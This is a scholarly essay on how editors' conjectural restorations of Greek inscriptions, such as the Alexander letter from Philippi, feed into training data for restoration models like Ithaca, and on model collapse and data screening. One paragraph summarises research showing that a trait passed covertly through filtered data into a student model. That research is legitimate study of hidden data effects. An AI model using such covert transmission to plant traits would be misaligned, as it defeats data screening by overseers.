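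Hammond thought that "jointly" would be redundant, since an embassy always represents a community, and that the journey was irrelevant. Badian answered that rival factions sometimes sent separate embassies and that inscriptions often mention envoys' journeys. In any case, "King" would be just as redundant, because everyone knew Alexander was king. Hammond also made the same charge against Badian, writing that the worst restorations rest on very few letters and are "inspired by a historical theory", and he cited Badian's as examples.

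Hammond was critical of some restorations. He had rejected "on Dysoron" later in the same text because Herodotus puts that mountain too far west. His view of the title could also have been right. Badian admitted that a future inscription might confirm it, but the two disagreed about whether this one did.

Hammond's other evidence had problems too. The Kalindoia inscription uses the title, but he came to accept that it went up in about 323 BC, at the end of Alexander's reign. He then cited a temple dedication at Priene in Asia Minor. Badian thought this was a later record of the dedication, because it was at the top of a side wall and the original would normally have been above the columns. Of the three inscriptions that seem to support early use of the title, one has the word only in brackets, and the other two may be too late to show it.

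Badian was right about the method. Bettermann's new edition, in *Der König kehrt zurück* (2025), leaves the gap open because inscriptions of the period sometimes give Alexander the title and sometimes omit it. But he reports that Paul Iversen's edition of the same year, 36 years after Badian first objected, keeps the restored "King" and uses it to help estimate the length of the lines, on which further restorations depend.

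### One doubtful letter

Badian's own suggestion for line 1 did no better. The first editors had read the letters *rsid* there, and he proposed some form of "Persis", the Persian heartland. Envoys that far away would explain why the city had the text carved before they came home. He presented this as one possibility among others. The epigrapher Miltiades Hatzopoulos had already made the same suggestion, which Badian had not seen. They reached it independently, but both started from the same four letters.

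Hatzopoulos inferred much more from it. He dated the inscription to 330 BC, when Alexander was in Persis, and concluded that Alexander considered the war over after taking Persepolis and meant to go home. No other document shows such a plan. Some scholars saw confirmation in a later clause that bans the sale of certain woodland until the embassy returns. They took this to mean a long absence, which would fit a distant king. But Bettermann points out that an embassy could be away for a long time without going far. Demosthenes complained that Athenian envoys once waited three months in Macedonia for Alexander's father to return from Thrace.

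Bettermann studied the surviving pieces, scans of squeezes of the lost ones, and the notebook of Charles Edson, who had examined all nine in 1938. He found that the horizontal stroke of the supposed delta is too high and that the letter is more probably a sigma. Edson had recorded only an upright stroke where others had read a rho. The reading "Persis" requires the delta, and Bettermann sees no other good reason to date the text to 330.

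He also found that one scholar's warning had been ignored. The first editor, Claude Vatin, had composed wording for lines 10–12 and stated that it only illustrated how the sentence might run and was not a restoration. Hatzopoulos later drew on it for a restoration in his own text.

Bettermann's date also depends on a restored word. He dates the inscription to late 335 BC, before Alexander left for Asia, because the woodland clause shows Alexander himself deciding about timber. Bettermann infers that Antipater, Alexander's deputy in Macedonia, made such decisions once Alexander had gone, because a boastful man in a character sketch by Theophrastus claims that Antipater let him export timber free of duty. Bettermann says that this approach needs no uncertain extra assumptions, but only the last two letters of "woodland" survive, and the first editor had restored "land". "Woodland" may well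 be right, but it is still a restoration, and Hammond used it to argue that Alexander was saving timber for a fleet, while Bettermann uses it to suggest an embargo against Athens.

### A word that came from a misreading

The same thing can happen where the text has no gap. In a poem by Michael Psellus on the death of a woman called Skleraina, the standard edition twice prints φιλάτη for "dearest", where Greek normally has φιλτάτη. The *Thesaurus Linguae Graecae*, the main digital collection of Greek texts, copied the edition. Its lexicon then recorded φιλάτη as a rare Byzantine form, based on these two places and a third in another author.

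Graziosi describes this case in the volume by Battezzato and colleagues. Logion flagged both places in the poem, so she and her colleagues checked two of the three manuscripts. Both manuscripts have the ordinary φιλτάτη. They could not see the third manuscript, which is in Florence, but Graziosi concludes that the editor misreported the manuscripts and that the third example in the lexicon is also a mistake.

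Before that, an editor who doubted φιλάτη could have looked it up in the lexicon and felt reassured, even though the lexicon's entry was based on the same edition. Logion's preference for common forms often produces bad corrections, but it was useful here because it only had to prompt someone to check the manuscripts. If the word had been a restoration in a lacuna, there would have been no manuscript reading to check.

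### What Ithaca learned from editors

Assael and colleagues kept editors' restorations in Ithaca's training texts because they wanted as much text as possible. Their program removed the signs marking these restorations, so a restored word looked the same as one that survives on the stone. Some of the letters hidden during training were therefore editors' guesses, which the network learned to repeat.

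Their main defence is that Ithaca only offers suggestions for scholars to weigh. They give the same answer to the charge of "history from square brackets", which they define as treating a restoration as ground truth when it is only one hypothesis among several. They add that existing conjectures belong in the training text, because experts reached them by induction and found them acceptable, and Ithaca aims to produce conjectures of the same kind. On dating, they call the model "no more or less circular in its reasoning than any other scholar".

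This answers the charge that Ithaca's restorations are presented as certain. Scholars learn from earlier scholars' guesses, and a model built without any of them would waste much expert work. But Assael and colleagues broke their own rule in the trial on IG II² 116 by treating an edition's restorations as ground truth.

The defence also leaves out what happens after the historian reads the list. A scholar who proposes "generals" can say that she took the word from an earlier edition, so her readers can avoid counting it twice. Ithaca gives the word and a percentage but can't show where the word came from. If it has merely returned an old guess, the historian may think a second source has confirmed it.

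### One guess counted five times

Suppose eight decrees from one city each name the board that proposed them. The name is legible on three, as "prytaneis" twice and "generals" once. An editor restores "generals" on a fourth stone, for no strong reason, and then cites that stone as a parallel to restore the same word on the other four. A model learns from all eight texts without the brackets that mark restorations. If nothing else in the decrees helps it choose, it will learn roughly how often each word occurs.

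| How the training text treats the five restorations | "Generals" | "Prytaneis" | Share for "generals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Counts them as one opinion | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Counts them as five legible words | 6 | 2 | 75% |

A historian now asks the model about a ninth decree. She has already considered the three legible stones and the editor's opinion, and thinks the two words equally likely. The model gives "generals" a probability of 75 per cent. If she treats the model as an independent source that is right three times out of four, she will raise her own estimate to 75 per cent. But the model was repeating the editor's opinion and would have given the same answer whichever word was on the ninth stone, so she should stay at 50 per cent.

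If she prints "generals" anyway, and the database adds her edition, the word will appear in seven texts out of nine and the next model will give it 78 per cent, even though nobody has found a new letter. Removing duplicates would not help either. Assael and colleagues removed 9,441 from their database, but these nine decrees are different texts that share one person's guess.

### When models learn from models

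The historian might have printed "generals" only because the model suggested it. Later models would then learn from an earlier model's output as well as from editors. This can badly degrade the later models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and the later versions wrote nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

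*Strong Model Collapse* (Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) later used a simplified kind of model to analyse mixtures of real and generated data mathematically. Even if only 1 per cent of the training data came from a flawed model, adding more data in the same proportions could eventually stop improving the results.

Restoration models are unlikely to end up writing nonsense, because the surviving letters stay in the database and archaeologists keep finding more. The danger is greater where historians most want help, with words and formulas that have so few legible examples that a handful of restorations can outnumber them.

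Editors also choose which suggestions to print, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and editors accept 80 per cent of its right suggestions and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Of every 100 suggestions, they print 48 right ones and eight wrong ones, so about 86 per cent of what enters the database is right. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that training on generated data made models worse at summarising news and at a mathematical task, but that screening the data first, even imperfectly, prevented this.

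The eight wrong suggestions get through because editors found them convincing, so the next model learns to make mistakes that editors are likely to accept. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studied many rounds of screening and retraining. In its mathematical analysis, the model improves at first but eventually settles on whatever the screener believes. Unless the screener is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. The paper's experiments, on simple statistical models and images of handwritten digits, matched this prediction. An editor of a lost text can screen only for plausibility, so a model retrained on the editor's selections would gradually come to reproduce editors' idea of what a Greek decree should say.

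Screening also removes only what the screener can see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect appeared only when both models had the same starting point, and nobody has shown it in restorations. But it is a reason not to assume that an expert's approval makes a suggestion harmless as training data.

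### Breaking the loop

The most thorough remedy is to train only on letters that survive. In the invented city, this would bring the model's figure for "generals" down to 33 per cent. It would also leave many gaps in heavily restored decrees, and the network would lose useful context, since many restorations of standard formulas are surely right. A compromise would let the network use the restored words as context but never reward it for predicting them. The guesses would still influence it, but less directly. Researchers could train both of these versions and one that treats restorations like surviving text, then compare how well all three predict surviving letters that have been hidden from them.

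Removing everything in brackets would not catch every guess. In Hatzopoulos's text of the Philippi inscription, the misreading is in the letters *rsid*, which are outside the brackets and marked with dots as doubtful. A strict version would leave out dotted letters too, but it would still have kept φιλάτη, because the editor printed it as an ordinary word.

Researchers could instead give restored text less weight, by multiplying the training penalty for each restored letter by a number below one. Giving every restoration a weight of a half would reduce "generals" only from 75 to 64 per cent, because five restorations at half weight still count for more than two legible words. A weight of a fifth would count the editor's judgement once and give 50 per cent, but somebody would have to know that the five restorations depended on each other. Editions rarely record this in a form that a program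 can read.

A better way to check a particular suggestion is to retrain the model without one editor's work. If the model strongly favours "generals" only when that editor's restorations are included, the historian knows that the suggestion reflects that editor's opinion. Assael and colleagues did something similar when they removed the disputed Athenian decrees from the training data before using Ithaca to date them. They list 17 database entries for those decrees and another 26 for new editions, additional pieces and duplicates, so removing one text can mean finding several entries. Ithaca took a week to train on a large bank of Google's AI chips, so nobody will retrain it for every editor, but doing so would be reasonable for a restoration that an important argument depends on. The check would still miss later editors who had copied the first one without saying so.

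As an easier check, the historian can search the training collection for the suggested phrase, with the brackets put back, and see how many examples are legible and who restored the others. In the invented city, she would find one legible "generals" and five restorations by the same person. The search can't prove which texts influenced the model, but it shows how much evidence there is apart from the model. A program that retrieves parallels, as Aeneas does for Latin, could show this automatically by marking the matching words that are not on the stone.

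All these remedies require the database to distinguish surviving text from restored text, and AI conjectures need a separate label. If an editor adopts a model's suggestion, the entry should name both the editor and the model. If it named only the editor, the entry would look like independent human support the next time a model proposed the same word. The label also has to be attached to the restored letters, as it can be in EpiDoc, because a general note in the introduction will be lost as soon as somebody copies the text into a training file.
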